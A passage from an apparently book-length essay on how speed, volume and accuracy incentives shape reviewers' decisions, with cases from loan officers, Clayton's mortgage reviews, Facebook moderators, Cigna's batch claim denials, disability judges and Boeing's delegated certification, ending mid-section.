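In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper tested how pay affects loan officers' judgment when they do no selling. They recruited just over 200 loan officers from Indian banks, with a median of ten years' experience, to judge real applications for small-business loans. A lender had already processed these applications, so the researchers knew how the loans had turned out and could pay the officers immediately. Each session had six applications: four for loans that borrowers were repaying, one for a loan in default and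 one that the lender had refused.

The researchers randomly assigned one of several pay schemes to each session. The baseline scheme paid 20 rupees for approving a good loan, nothing for approving a bad one and 10 for refusing. An officer who cared only about money would approve any loan with more than a 50% chance of repayment. The volume scheme paid 20 rupees for every approval and nothing for a refusal, so the same officer would approve everything. The penalty scheme paid 50 rupees for approving a good loan, took away 100 for approving a bad one and paid nothing for a refusal, so she would approve only loans with at least a two-thirds chance of repayment (50 × 2/3 = 100 × 1/3).

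| | Baseline | Volume | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applications approved | 72% | 84% | 69% |
| Good loans approved | 78% | 87% | 75% |
| Bad loans refused | 28% | 19% | 39% |
| Lender's own refusals also refused | 51% | 29% | 48% |
| All decisions correct | 64% | 65% | 64% |

Paying loan officers for volume cut the share of bad loans they caught from 28% to 19%. A bank that tracked only the share of correct decisions would have missed the drop, because most applications were good and the officers approved more of those too.

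Volume pay seems to have lowered the officers' standards without making them worse at judging loans. They approved 87% of the good loans and 81% of the bad ones, a gap of six percentage points, the same as under the baseline (78% and 72%). They did not read significantly less of each file, although officers from private banks cut their effort sharply. Under the penalty scheme, officers approved 75% of the good loans and 61% of the bad ones, a gap of 14 points, and read about 0.4 more sections per file, from an average of about five.

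The finding on effort is weak evidence against Holmstrom and Milgrom, because every officer had six files per session however fast she worked. In a bank with a full queue, skimming files would let her approve more loans.

Loan officers on the volume scheme still refused about one application in six, even though each refusal cost them 20 rupees. Cole and colleagues attribute this partly to the officers' concern for their careers and reputations. An employer can count on some of that concern, but it didn't stop the officers from approving four out of five bad loans.

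### The last day of the month

A monthly quota concentrates the pressure in the last few days of the month. Tzioumis and Gee (2013), in *Nonlinear incentives and mortgage officers' decisions*, used daily records from a US commercial bank that checked its mortgage officers against their quota at the end of each month. The officers' output rose steeply as the end of the month approached, because they processed applications faster and approved some marginal ones. Borrowers whose loans were made on the last working day of the month were more likely to fall behind on payments.

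Applications arrive evenly through the month, yet about half of all loans go through in the final week. The bank's quota probably explains much of this pattern, but borrowers who are short of money may also prefer to complete a loan at the end of the month. *Temporal Focal Points and Economic Outcomes*, a study of US mortgage lending, finds that such borrowers add to month-end volume.

In the same study, lenders approve Black applicants less often early in the month, with a gap of 2.4 percentage points that other factors don't explain. The gap closes by the end of the month. Loans made to Black borrowers in the last week are also relatively less likely to default, which suggests that lenders had been refusing good applicants in the earlier weeks. Pressure to approve can therefore correct mistaken refusals, but not reliably, because an applicant's chances still depend on the date.

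### Countrywide's fast lane

In 2007 the market for subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit, collapsed. Countrywide, one of the largest US mortgage lenders, switched its subprime division to prime loans for sale to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. The division called its process the "High Speed Swim Lane". According to the government's later lawsuit, the division removed checkpoints, let loan processors clear many loans without an underwriter and based the processors' bonuses on volume.

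Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac didn't inspect every loan they bought. They relied on Countrywide's assurance that the loans were of "investment quality", so no one downstream was likely to repeat a check that Countrywide had skipped. Midpage's (2015) summary of the court case gives three measures of the resulting loan quality. In Countrywide's internal quality reports, the share of loans rated "high risk" rose above 80% at one point. Separate audits found about 30% severely unsatisfactory, and the government's experts estimated that about 43% had material defects. All three figures are very high, but they use different definitions and shouldn't be averaged.

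In 2013 a jury found Countrywide, its new owner Bank of America, and Rebecca Mairone, the executive who had led the program, liable for fraud. The judge ordered the bank to pay $1.27 billion and Mairone $1 million. An appeals court reversed both penalties in May 2016, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2016).

The court reversed because the government had not shown fraud. Countrywide had promised in its contracts to deliver sound loans, and the government argued that it later knowingly delivered bad ones, but deliberately breaking a promise isn't fraud in itself. Burr & Forman's *I Meant it at the Time* explains that the government had to present evidence that Countrywide already intended to break its promise when it signed the contracts, but offered none. The court did not find that the loans were good or that the process was safe.

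### Clayton's refusals

Unlike Countrywide, which took reviewers out of the process, Clayton Holdings let its reviewers refuse loans, but its clients could overrule them. Wall Street banks bought mortgages in bulk and packaged them into securities, which paid investors out of the borrowers' repayments. Before buying a pool of loans, a bank often hired Clayton to check some of them against the lending standards. Clayton's former president told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010), the body Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, that Clayton was the largest firm of its kind in the United States and Europe.

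Clayton gave the Commission its results from reviewing about 911,000 loans in 2006 and the first half of 2007. According to HuffPost, 72% met the standards or had offsetting strengths, such as a large down payment. The other 255,802 (28%) failed. The banks waived 100,653 of those failures (39%) and took the loans.

Many more defective loans probably got through because Clayton never saw them. Near the end of the boom, banks sometimes had it check as little as 5% of a pool, or 50 loans out of 1,000. If 28% of those failed, Clayton would reject 14, and the bank would waive five or six and return the others. If the remaining 950 loans were equally bad, another 266 would be defective. The true number might be lower, because banks sometimes had Clayton check the loans that seemed riskiest. Either way, a bank that received such a result had good reason to check the rest of the pool.

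Clayton complained that industry analysts had misinterpreted its reports (Inside Mortgage Finance's *Clayton Defends Non-Agency MBS Due Diligence* (2010)). Some caution is fair, because a failing grade meant that a loan broke the guidelines, and many such borrowers might still repay. A bank could reasonably take that risk on a loan it planned to keep. But these banks were passing the risk on to investors, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that many of the documents they gave investors didn't disclose the reviews' findings.

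Clayton's reviewers could record a refusal, but the final decision belonged to the client, who wanted the loans and was paying for the review. Marta was in a similar position when the ward manager released the drugs she had put on hold. The reviewers' refusals were still useful later, because Clayton logged each failure and waiver, and investigators could count how often the banks had overruled it.

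### Charging bad loans back to the officer

Defenders of volume pay can argue that the problem is paying for loans regardless of how they turn out. An officer who loses her bonus when a loan goes bad has a reason to be careful. The Indian experiment partly supports this. Officers refused 39% of bad loans when they lost 100 rupees for each one they approved, and the bank's profit per approved loan rose by roughly 3% of the median loan size.

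But the officers in that experiment normally got their money the same day. When Cole and colleagues delayed payment by three months, the penalty no longer produced extra effort. Real defaults often take longer than three months to appear. A bank also can't recover much from the officer. The small-business loans in New England averaged hundreds of thousands of dollars, far more than she could repay. In another version of the experiment, officers began with 200 rupees of their own to lose, but this made little difference to their effort or to the bank's profits.

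A penalty for defaults can also lead officers to make more loans rather than screen applicants more carefully. *Financial Incentives and Loan Officer Behavior* (Behr, Drexler and colleagues, 2019) studied an international bank that paid for volume but withdrew the bonus if more than 3% of an officer's loans were in default. Officers close to losing their bonuses monitored their existing borrowers more closely, as the bank would want, but they also made more loans. The evidence that they screened applicants better was weaker. Making more loans helps because the penalty depends on the default rate. An officer with four defaults among 100 loans is over the limit at 4%, but if she adds 40 new loans, which haven't had time to go bad, her rate falls to 2.9%.

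The New England bank also had a safeguard, which made officers ineligible for the bonus if reviewers judged more than 5% of their approvals unsatisfactory. The reviewers didn't have to wait for loans to default, but defaults still rose by about a quarter. The reviewers may have had little to object to, because the approved loans looked sound on paper and the officers had left out what the documents didn't show. An employer that pays for volume and relies on later checks would need someone to make the judgment again from the original evidence, with a new interview if the first decision depended on one. The employer would then be paying for much of the careful work that the bonus discouraged, and a fixed salary for the first reviewer would probably be cheaper.

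## Speed and accuracy scores in content moderation

Companies that moderate social networks employ content moderators to decide whether posts break the rules. They score each moderator's accuracy by having a second person judge a sample of her cases again, and her managers also track how fast she works. Most posts are already online when she sees them, so she reviews them later than a reviewer at a checkpoint would, but she faces much the same pressures.

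### How a moderator works

At Facebook, a post entered the moderators' queue when a user reported it or software flagged it as a possible violation, according to *QUEST* (2021), a simulation study of the company's review system. Service-level agreements covered the time between a post entering the queue and someone making a decision. Like a pharmacy's 15-minute promise, they applied to the wait, not to any one person's output.

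*The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019) draws on interviews with a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a contractor that moderated Facebook and Instagram posts in Phoenix, Arizona. One of them, whom Newton calls Miguel, had to decide whether each post broke Facebook's rules and, if so, which rule. If he correctly removed a post but cited the wrong rule, he lost points.

The policy consisted of public standards, longer internal guidelines and near-daily updates that sometimes contradicted each other. Six employees told Newton they had made mistakes because an outdated instruction appeared at the top of their feed.

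Miguel spent less than 30 seconds on each post and judged up to 400 a day. He officially had no quota, but managers asked him to explain himself when his count fell into the 200s, which is close to having a quota. Other moderators may have had more posts to judge. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 600 to 800 items a day, or 36 to 48 seconds each over an eight-hour shift.

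Each week, Facebook randomly picked 50 or 60 of Miguel's roughly 1,500 decisions for an audit. A quality reviewer, also employed by Cognizant, decided those cases again, and Facebook's own staff checked some of the reviewer's decisions. Miguel's accuracy score was the share of audited decisions that the auditors agreed with. The target was 95%, and a moderator who fell below it could lose his job after coaching and a remedial program. The site's overall score was about 92%.

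### What agreement with an auditor measures

Miguel objected that "accuracy is only judged by agreement". If he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, the decision counted as correct.

A moderator scored this way gains by guessing what the auditor will decide. Suppose the written rule bans a certain kind of post, but auditors allow four out of five of them. A moderator who removes every such post will match the auditor 20% of the time, while one who allows them all will match 80% of the time. Something similar could have happened in Phoenix, where the standards didn't explicitly cover erotic asphyxiation. Three former moderators said a team leader had made up a rule allowing images of choking unless the fingers pressed into the skin. Whether or not Facebook would have accepted that rule, a moderator whose auditor followed it had good reason to follow it too.

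Auditing more posts doesn't expose a mistake that everyone makes. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, points out that auditors share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they measure. If the rulebook is wrong, the quality figure can be wrong in ways nobody inside the process can see.

Even if the auditor makes no mistakes, a moderator can have a high accuracy score and a low catch rate, like the pharmacist who signed every prescription. If 10% of posts break the rules, a moderator who catches half of them and never removes a harmless post scores 95%.

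Measuring agreement is still worthwhile because users who post the same thing should get the same result whichever moderator sees it, and for many posts there is no better standard than a second trained person's judgment. But trained people often disagree. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* reports agreement of 0.50 among its annotators on short posts, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A moderator with a queue full of borderline hate speech may therefore miss a 95% target without being careless.

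### How far the score moves by chance

Suppose a moderator judges 400 posts a day and an auditor judges 20 of them again. Each disagreement lowers her accuracy score by five percentage points, so two or more disagreements put her below a 95% target. The table gives her chance of missing the target, depending on how often the auditor would agree with her if he checked every post.

| True agreement rate | Below 95% on one day (20 audited) | Below 95% over five days (100 audited) |
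|---|---|---|
| 98% | 6% | 2% |
| 95% | 26% | 38% |
| 90% | 61% | 94% |

A moderator whose true accuracy equals the target will miss it about one day in four, and one who is well below it will still pass on about two days in five. A week's audits separate a 98% moderator from a 90% moderator much better, but a 95% moderator will often score just under the target however many posts the auditor checks. In Phoenix, with 50 audited decisions a week, a moderator with a true rate of 95% would have missed the target in about 46% of weeks.

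Moderators in Phoenix could appeal against a mark, which they called "getting the point back". Two or three disputed posts could put a job at risk, so they had good reason to appeal every time. NYU Stern's report on outsourced moderation found that disputes with quality reviewers took up time and attention and soured the atmosphere. One former quality reviewer told Newton that moderators had tried to intimidate him into changing his rulings five or six times in a year, that some had waited at his car, and that he began bringing a gun to work. A reviewer under that kind of pressure has a reason to agree with the moderator, which raises the score without improving any decisions.

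### Why an accuracy target doesn't undo a speed target

An accuracy target doesn't give a moderator more time. Suppose she has 400 minutes a day. At one minute per post, she judges 400 posts and the auditors agree with 90% of her decisions. At two minutes per post, they agree with 98%, but she judges only 200 posts and her manager asks why. If she can't meet both targets by working carefully, she will look for quicker ways to raise her accuracy score, such as learning the auditors' habits and contesting every error they mark. She can also save time by skipping any check that the auditors don't make, since that won't lower her score.

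The accuracy score exposes some of the careless work that a speed target alone would reward. If 10% of posts break the rules, a moderator who leaves everything up without looking has a true agreement rate of 90%, and by the figures above a week of audits will probably expose her. If she were judged on speed alone, she would look like the best worker. But a moderator who catches half of the bad posts is much harder to tell from a good one. Auditors could find her more easily by sampling more of the posts likely to break the rules, or by using test items with known answers.

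This is a narrower version of the problem with paying loan officers for volume. The moderator's employer does measure care, but only the part that results in agreement.

### Applying a client's rules

Miguel could remove a post without asking anyone, but he had no authority to change the rule he was applying. Facebook wrote the policy and set the accuracy target, while Cognizant employed the moderators and could dismiss them. Every moderator Newton asked said Cognizant's managers discouraged them from raising questions with Facebook, apparently for fear of annoying the client. Moderators who saw a rule fail hundreds of times a week therefore had little chance of telling anyone who could change it.

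The contract also made appeals harder. Cognizant began requiring moderators to get a subject expert's approval before appealing to the quality reviewer. Some moderators who had missed too many points took their cases to Facebook for a final decision, but Newton heard that Cognizant sometimes fired them before Facebook got through the backlog.

About 800 moderators at Cognizant's site in Tampa, Florida, worked toward a 98% accuracy target. Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reported in 2019 that the site regularly missed it. The target was part of the contract, according to Outsource Accelerator, and CRN's *Cognizant Getting $200M From Facebook To Moderate Violent Content* valued Cognizant's Facebook work at $200 million. A contractor in this position has a commercial reason to want its auditors to agree with its moderators. Facebook's checks on the auditors would have limited the effect of this incentive,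 but only in the cases Facebook reviewed.

Facebook told Newton that the Phoenix stories didn't reflect the daily experience of most of its contractors, and Cognizant said it would investigate the safety and management problems. Facebook also promised regular audits of its outsourcing partners, NDTV reported. In October 2019 Cognizant announced that it would leave this kind of work, saying the work no longer fitted its strategy (The Verge's *Facebook content moderation vendor quits the business after Verge investigations*). Newton's dozen interviews can't show how often moderators lost their jobs over the score, but the scoring system applied to everyone at the site.

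The choking rule is one good reason for a network not to let each contractor write its own policy. But moderators need a way to report that a rule is wrong or unclear without losing points or time. An employer could let them mark a post "rule unclear", send it to someone who can change the policy, and leave it out of both scores. Ohio's pharmacy rules similarly stop the timing of a prescription when the pharmacist has doubts about it.

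### Staff cuts and automated decisions since 2025

TikTok now has far fewer people moderating EU content and lets software make most of the removals. It had 6,287 moderators in late 2023 and 6,354 in the first half of 2024 (Euronews, 2024). By the first half of 2026 it had 3,738, and software made 94.1% of its removals without human review (Shopifreaks, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, 2026). TikTok's EU audience grew from 135.9 million in October 2023 (Social Media Today) to 189 million, so the number of users per moderator rose from about 22,000 to 51,000.

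These numbers don't prove that each moderator has more to do, because software now judges many of the posts that people used to judge. TikTok's counts of staff and removals also don't include the time moderators spend on posts they leave up. But software probably handles the easy cases first. If the remaining posts are harder, a handling time based on the old queue will be too short for them.

The cuts have continued at other companies and in places that TikTok's EU totals don't cover. In August 2025 TikTok announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London, and some of those it dismissed are fighting back (Elton (2026), *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). Layoffs in Ireland and Spain have affected hundreds more people at TikTok and Meta, which are also moving part of the work elsewhere (Israel (2026), *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*).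 Meta said in June 2026 that AI did half of its content review, and it planned to replace 90% of its review staff, according to Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*.

*Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a Guardian report in which one Meta employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Employees also said Meta's AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations (Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

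Both accounts could be true, since an average can hide poor results in smaller languages. Meta's comparison would also be less informative if its human reviewers had tight limits on handling time, because they might have done better with more time. If a "mistake" in these tests means a disagreement with Meta's own auditors, the result has the same weakness as Miguel's score. Agarwal and colleagues say people have moved from deciding cases to measuring the software's decisions, so any error in the rulebook now affects both the software and the people who check it.

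### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report on their moderation at least every six months. The reports must include the error rates of automated systems and moderators' qualifications and languages (European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*). The language data can show gaps that aren't visible in the total number of moderators. In 2024, for example, TikTok had six moderators for Estonian and none for Maltese or Irish.

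The first reports on a common template cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the platforms' own figures for their automated systems, including these:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision (share of removals that were right) | Recall (the catch rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
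| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

In YouTube's figures, accuracy is 98.9% but the catch rate is close to zero, which is possible when most posts are harmless. The rules don't define accuracy, so the platforms may also have calculated their figures differently. The table is therefore a poor guide to which platform moderates best.

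A change in how accuracy is defined can also look like a change in quality. TikTok (2023) judged its automated moderation by the outcomes of users' appeals. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of that year. Its figure for the next six months was 91.8%, but that figure was reported on the common template, so the drop doesn't show that its moderation got worse.

Appeals are a useful check, but a platform that uses them to define its accuracy can improve the figure by granting fewer. Agarwal and colleagues suggest using them to test a target the platform has set in advance. If a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong and then reverses 47,000 out of a million on appeal, it has admitted to an error rate of at least 4.7%. Even if a third of those reversals were goodwill, the rate would be about 3.1%, still above the target. The test can't show that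 moderation is good, since many people never appeal. The Act also doesn't require platforms to set such a target.

Users have appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms under the Act, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission. People mostly appeal when they think a decision was wrong, so the error rate for all decisions is probably much lower. Users can also appeal to an outside body, Appeals Centre Europe, which has found the platforms wrong in more than 1,700 cases (Glismann (2026), in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*). Its reviewers don't work for the platforms, so they have no score that depends on agreeing with the platforms' decisions.

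## Individual review and batch sign-off in benefit claims

Miguel had less than 30 seconds for each Facebook post, but he looked at every post before deciding. In individual review, the reviewer considers the facts of a single case before deciding it. In batch sign-off, she approves many items at once without having examined each one. Doctors at a large US health insurer have used batch sign-off to refuse payment for medical tests, and patients are now asking a court whether a doctor who signs 50 refusals at once has decided any of them.

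### When one decision can cover many cases

Sometimes a reviewer can properly settle a whole group of cases at once. If a manufacturer recalls a contaminated lot of a drug, Marta can hold every prescription filled from that lot without opening a chart, because nothing in a patient's chart would make the drug safe. But she can't approve 50 doses of a blood thinner as a group, because the right dose depends on each patient's weight, kidneys and other medicines.

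A decision about a group counts as a decision about each case if the rule depends only on facts that all the cases share and someone has checked that each case has them. The reviewer must also be able to remove a case that doesn't fit. A benefits office could reject all late applications in one batch if the recorded dates were right and the rule allowed no exceptions. If the rule excused people who had been in hospital, the office would have to look for them first.

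### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, has used a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", on bills for certain tests and treatments. For each test, Cigna lists the diagnoses that make it medically necessary. A doctor who bills for a vitamin D test submits one code for the test and another for the patient's diagnosis. If the list pairs the two codes, Cigna pays automatically. If it doesn't, the software flags the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

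In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's medical directors signed claim denials in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. According to internal Cigna records, the medical directors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. One director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. That many denials would take one person about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each, or about three years at three minutes each.

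Because 1.2 seconds is an average over batches, it doesn't show how long a doctor spent on any particular claim. A doctor who passed 49 claims in ten seconds and studied the fiftieth for 50 seconds would have the same average. But if the average is right, at most one claim in 50 got a full minute of attention, and at most one in 250 got five minutes.

Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team developed the system, told ProPublica that reviewing every denial by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors. Under the staffing formula, reviewing 300,000 denials at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or two months' work for nearly 80 full-time doctors.

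Hiring them would probably have cost more than the denials saved. Former executives said an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse screens the claim before a doctor reviews it, so Cigna had simply paid many small claims. In 2014 it added a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, after estimating that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per claim. If an individual review cost $200, reviewing those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, so refusing them would save money only if Cigna's doctors didn't review them individually.

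Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received a PxDx denial for a $350 vitamin D test that his doctor had ordered for bone pain. The test had shown a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

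### Cigna's defense

Cigna describes PxDx as simple sorting technology that helps it pay doctors faster. The company says it applies the process to only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and only after treatment, so no patient goes without care because of it. It automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks this way, and a doctor can resubmit a denied claim with an updated code. Patients who used a doctor in Cigna's network shouldn't receive a bill for a denied test.

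These figures are compatible with ProPublica's. If the 300,000 denials were the other 6%, PxDx handled about five million claims in those two months. It could have sped up payment for most of them while doctors signed the denials without reading them.

Cigna also says that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims and that any savings go to its clients, such as the employers who sponsor health plans. A later ProPublica article pointed out that the original story hadn't accused the doctors of having such an incentive. But the patients' *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that Cigna both funds and runs most of the plans in question, in which case denying a claim would save Cigna's own money.

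Cigna (2023) also says that the software is neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. A program that compares codes with a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but a very simple one, and Cigna has good reason to reject the label "AI". The label makes little difference to whether anyone reviewed a claim, since a doctor can just as easily sign the output of a lookup table as that of a neural network without reading it.

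A better argument for Cigna is that these claims can properly be decided as a group. If Cigna covers a vitamin D test only for the 200 or so diagnosis codes on its list, every claim without one of those codes fails for the same reason, and opening the file wouldn't change the result. The company says it largely based the process on Medicare's, which also rejects bills that lack an acceptable diagnosis code. ProPublica reports that Medicare's system blocks wrongly coded claims but doesn't refuse payment on medical grounds.

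Cigna's letter told van Terheyden that his test was not medically necessary, which depended on his symptoms as well as on a code. A missing code can also mean only that the doctor's office entered the wrong one, as Cigna accepts when it invites offices to resubmit. A batch of claims with mismatched codes is therefore likely to include some from patients who needed the test, and the medical director can't identify them from the codes alone.

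### What the judge decided in March 2025

Patients sued Cigna in 2023 and asked to represent everyone whose claims it had denied through PxDx. They allege their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that it had kept this promise because its doctors were the ones using PxDx.

*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) rejected that argument. Judge Dale Drozd wrote that Cigna's reading would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and that this conflicted with the plans' plain language. He reached this conclusion even assuming Cigna had discretion to interpret the plans, which would have required him to defer to any reasonable reading.

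The patients also relied on a California law under which only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may refuse care as medically unnecessary. Drozd found that they had alleged a violation. They claimed that the software made the denials and that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request couldn't even oversee it. The provision he applied sets no minimum time, but he used the time per decision as evidence of who had made it.

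The ruling doesn't establish that Cigna did any of this. A judge considering a motion to dismiss asks only whether the plaintiffs have stated a plausible claim, as Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains. Drozd had to treat their allegations as true, including the 1.2-second figure they took from ProPublica. He dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified any plan terms entitling them to the tests. Three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, couldn't pursue the claims about PxDx because Cigna presented evidence that it hadn't used the process on their bills and they offered none in reply.

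### The lawsuit in late 2026

In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admitted that it had used PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim before they approved a denial.

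Cigna's account is consistent with former employees' statements that medical directors saw no patient records, because a doctor can read the codes on a claim without seeing the patient's chart. But nobody can read a claim and compare it with a coverage policy in 1.2 seconds. If that average is right, the doctors could have done what Cigna describes for at most a small share of the claims.

No trial has tested the figure. According to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that both sides filed in August, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses under oath. Two of the original plaintiffs were still pursuing the case. The two sides proposed that the plaintiffs ask by October 29, 2026, to represent other patients, and that Cigna respond in January 2027. The court has scheduled the trial for November 30, 2027. A second group of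 patients is suing over PxDx in Connecticut, and the two cases share Cigna's witnesses.

### Disability judges and the quicker decision

Time pressure in a benefits system can also lead to too many approvals. The US Social Security Administration employs administrative law judges to hear appeals from people whose disability claims it has turned down. According to Administrative Law Matters' *Administrative Independence and Decisional Autonomy*, the chief judge set each of them a goal of 500 to 700 "legally sufficient decisions" a year. A judge who works 2,000 hours a year has four hours per case at the bottom of that range, and less than three at the top, to cover the medical file, the hearing and the written decision.

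The judges' union sued in 2013, calling the goal an illegal quota. Ohlemacher (2013), in *Judges sue Social Security over case 'quotas'*, reported the union's allegation that judges sometimes awarded benefits they might otherwise have denied, to clear cases faster. Granting a claim is quicker because a claimant who wins has no reason to appeal, while a judge who denies one has to explain the evidence well enough for the denial to survive an appeal.

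Suppose a grant takes 2.5 hours, a denial takes four, and a judge works 2,000 hours a year. If she hears 600 cases and grants half of them, she needs 1,950 hours. If she has to decide 700, she needs 2,275 hours at the same grant rate. To finish in 2,000 hours without hurrying any case, she would have to grant about 76% of them.

The evidence that judges awarded benefits just to clear cases faster is weak. Randall Frye, the union's president, said he had never done so and couldn't name a judge who had, as a skeptical Courthouse News column pointed out. Few judges would admit to it, though, and one who leans toward the quicker outcome may not notice. A judge in Huntington, West Virginia, denied only four of the 1,284 cases he decided in fiscal year 2010, but his record is poor support for the union's claim because he later pleaded guilty to taking illegal payments from a lawyer whose clients'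 claims he had granted.

National figures don't fit a simple version of the argument either. Judges granted roughly six in ten cases in 2010 and fewer than half by 2014, while the goal stayed in place. But other things also changed, including how closely the agency watched its most generous judges, so the fall doesn't show that the goal had no effect. A better test would follow individual judges as their caseloads changed, as Frakes and Wasserman did with patent examiners.

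The union lost its appeal in January 2015. A lower court had dismissed the suit because a 1978 civil service law provided other remedies for such complaints, according to Justia's *Ass'n of Admin. Law Judges v. Colvin* (2015). Writing for the majority in *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Colvin*, Posner (2015) accepted that a high enough quota leads a worker to spend less time on each task and that the goal might affect the judges' decisions, but he didn't accept that it compromised their independence. The ABA Journal's *Posner ruling tosses Social Security judges' grievance claim* reports that he compared the judges to workers on a poultry-processing line. The court didn't decide whether the goal had led judges to grant weak claims.

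Cigna's medical directors could deny a claim with a click, but to approve one they would have had to open the file and override the software. For the disability judges, as for patent examiners, approval was quicker than denial. Pressure for speed can therefore work against the employer's interests, since the Social Security Administration gained nothing by paying weak claims.

### Laws that require a clinician to refuse

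Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would struggle to comply with state law, which requires them to be objective and flexible in each case.

California added to its own rule with SB 1120, in force since January 2025. Under this law, only a competent licensed clinician, not software, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and the clinician must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Insurers also can't use software that relies solely on data about groups of patients. The law covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so an insurer can't avoid it by describing its system as simple sorting rather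 than AI.

SB 1120 rules out signing a batch of 50 denials unread, because a doctor who does so hasn't considered any patient's circumstances. But the law sets no minimum time for a denial, no limit on a clinician's caseload and no rule on how insurers pay or rank clinicians. An insurer could give a doctor 400 files a day and score them on speed, and a regulator would then have to show that the doctor hadn't really considered the files.

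Texas and Arizona have passed similar laws. Texas has barred insurers' automated systems from making such denials, in whole or in part, since September 2025. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Arizona's wording addresses batch sign-off most directly, but neither law sets a review time, a caseload limit or a rule on reviewers' pay.

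Drozd expected California's older clinician rule to lead insurers to pay more claims. That is plausible if clinicians review the files, because denials would then take longer than approvals, which software can still issue instantly. But if clinicians can simply sign denials without reviewing the files, denials stay quick and the rule changes little. Regulators could more easily tell whether clinicians were reviewing files if insurers had to record how many denials each clinician signs in a day and how long each file stays open.

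Medicare, the federal health program mainly for older people, began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states in January 2026. Private companies use AI and other tools to screen requests for selected services, such as skin substitutes and a type of knee surgery, before Medicare agrees to pay. Only a licensed clinician may decide that a request doesn't meet Medicare's coverage rules. The design Medicare announced in 2025 includes no minimum time per refusal and no cap on a clinician's caseload.

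Its payment terms add to the pressure. Each company receives a share of the spending its reviews avert, which Medicare adjusts for the quality of the company's work. Even if the clinicians earn a fixed salary, their employer earns more when they refuse. If the software has already drafted a refusal, accepting it is both quicker and more profitable for the company than overturning it.

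## Undue pressure on Boeing's delegated certification engineers

Unlike the companies in Medicare's pilot, which earn more from their clinicians' refusals, Boeing earns more when its reviewers approve, because it can't deliver an airliner without a certificate that the aircraft is safe to operate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, is responsible for these certificates but often lets Boeing employees issue them.

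This arrangement is called an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The FAA authorizes a company to carry out some of the agency's checks, and employees called unit members do the work. Boeing has had an ODA since 2009, and its unit had more than 1,000 people in early 2024, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, which Congress ordered. Some unit members approve designs and witness tests, while others inspect aircraft. Boeing pays them, but in this role they are supposed to represent the FAA. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* calls the practice nearly universal among manufacturers.

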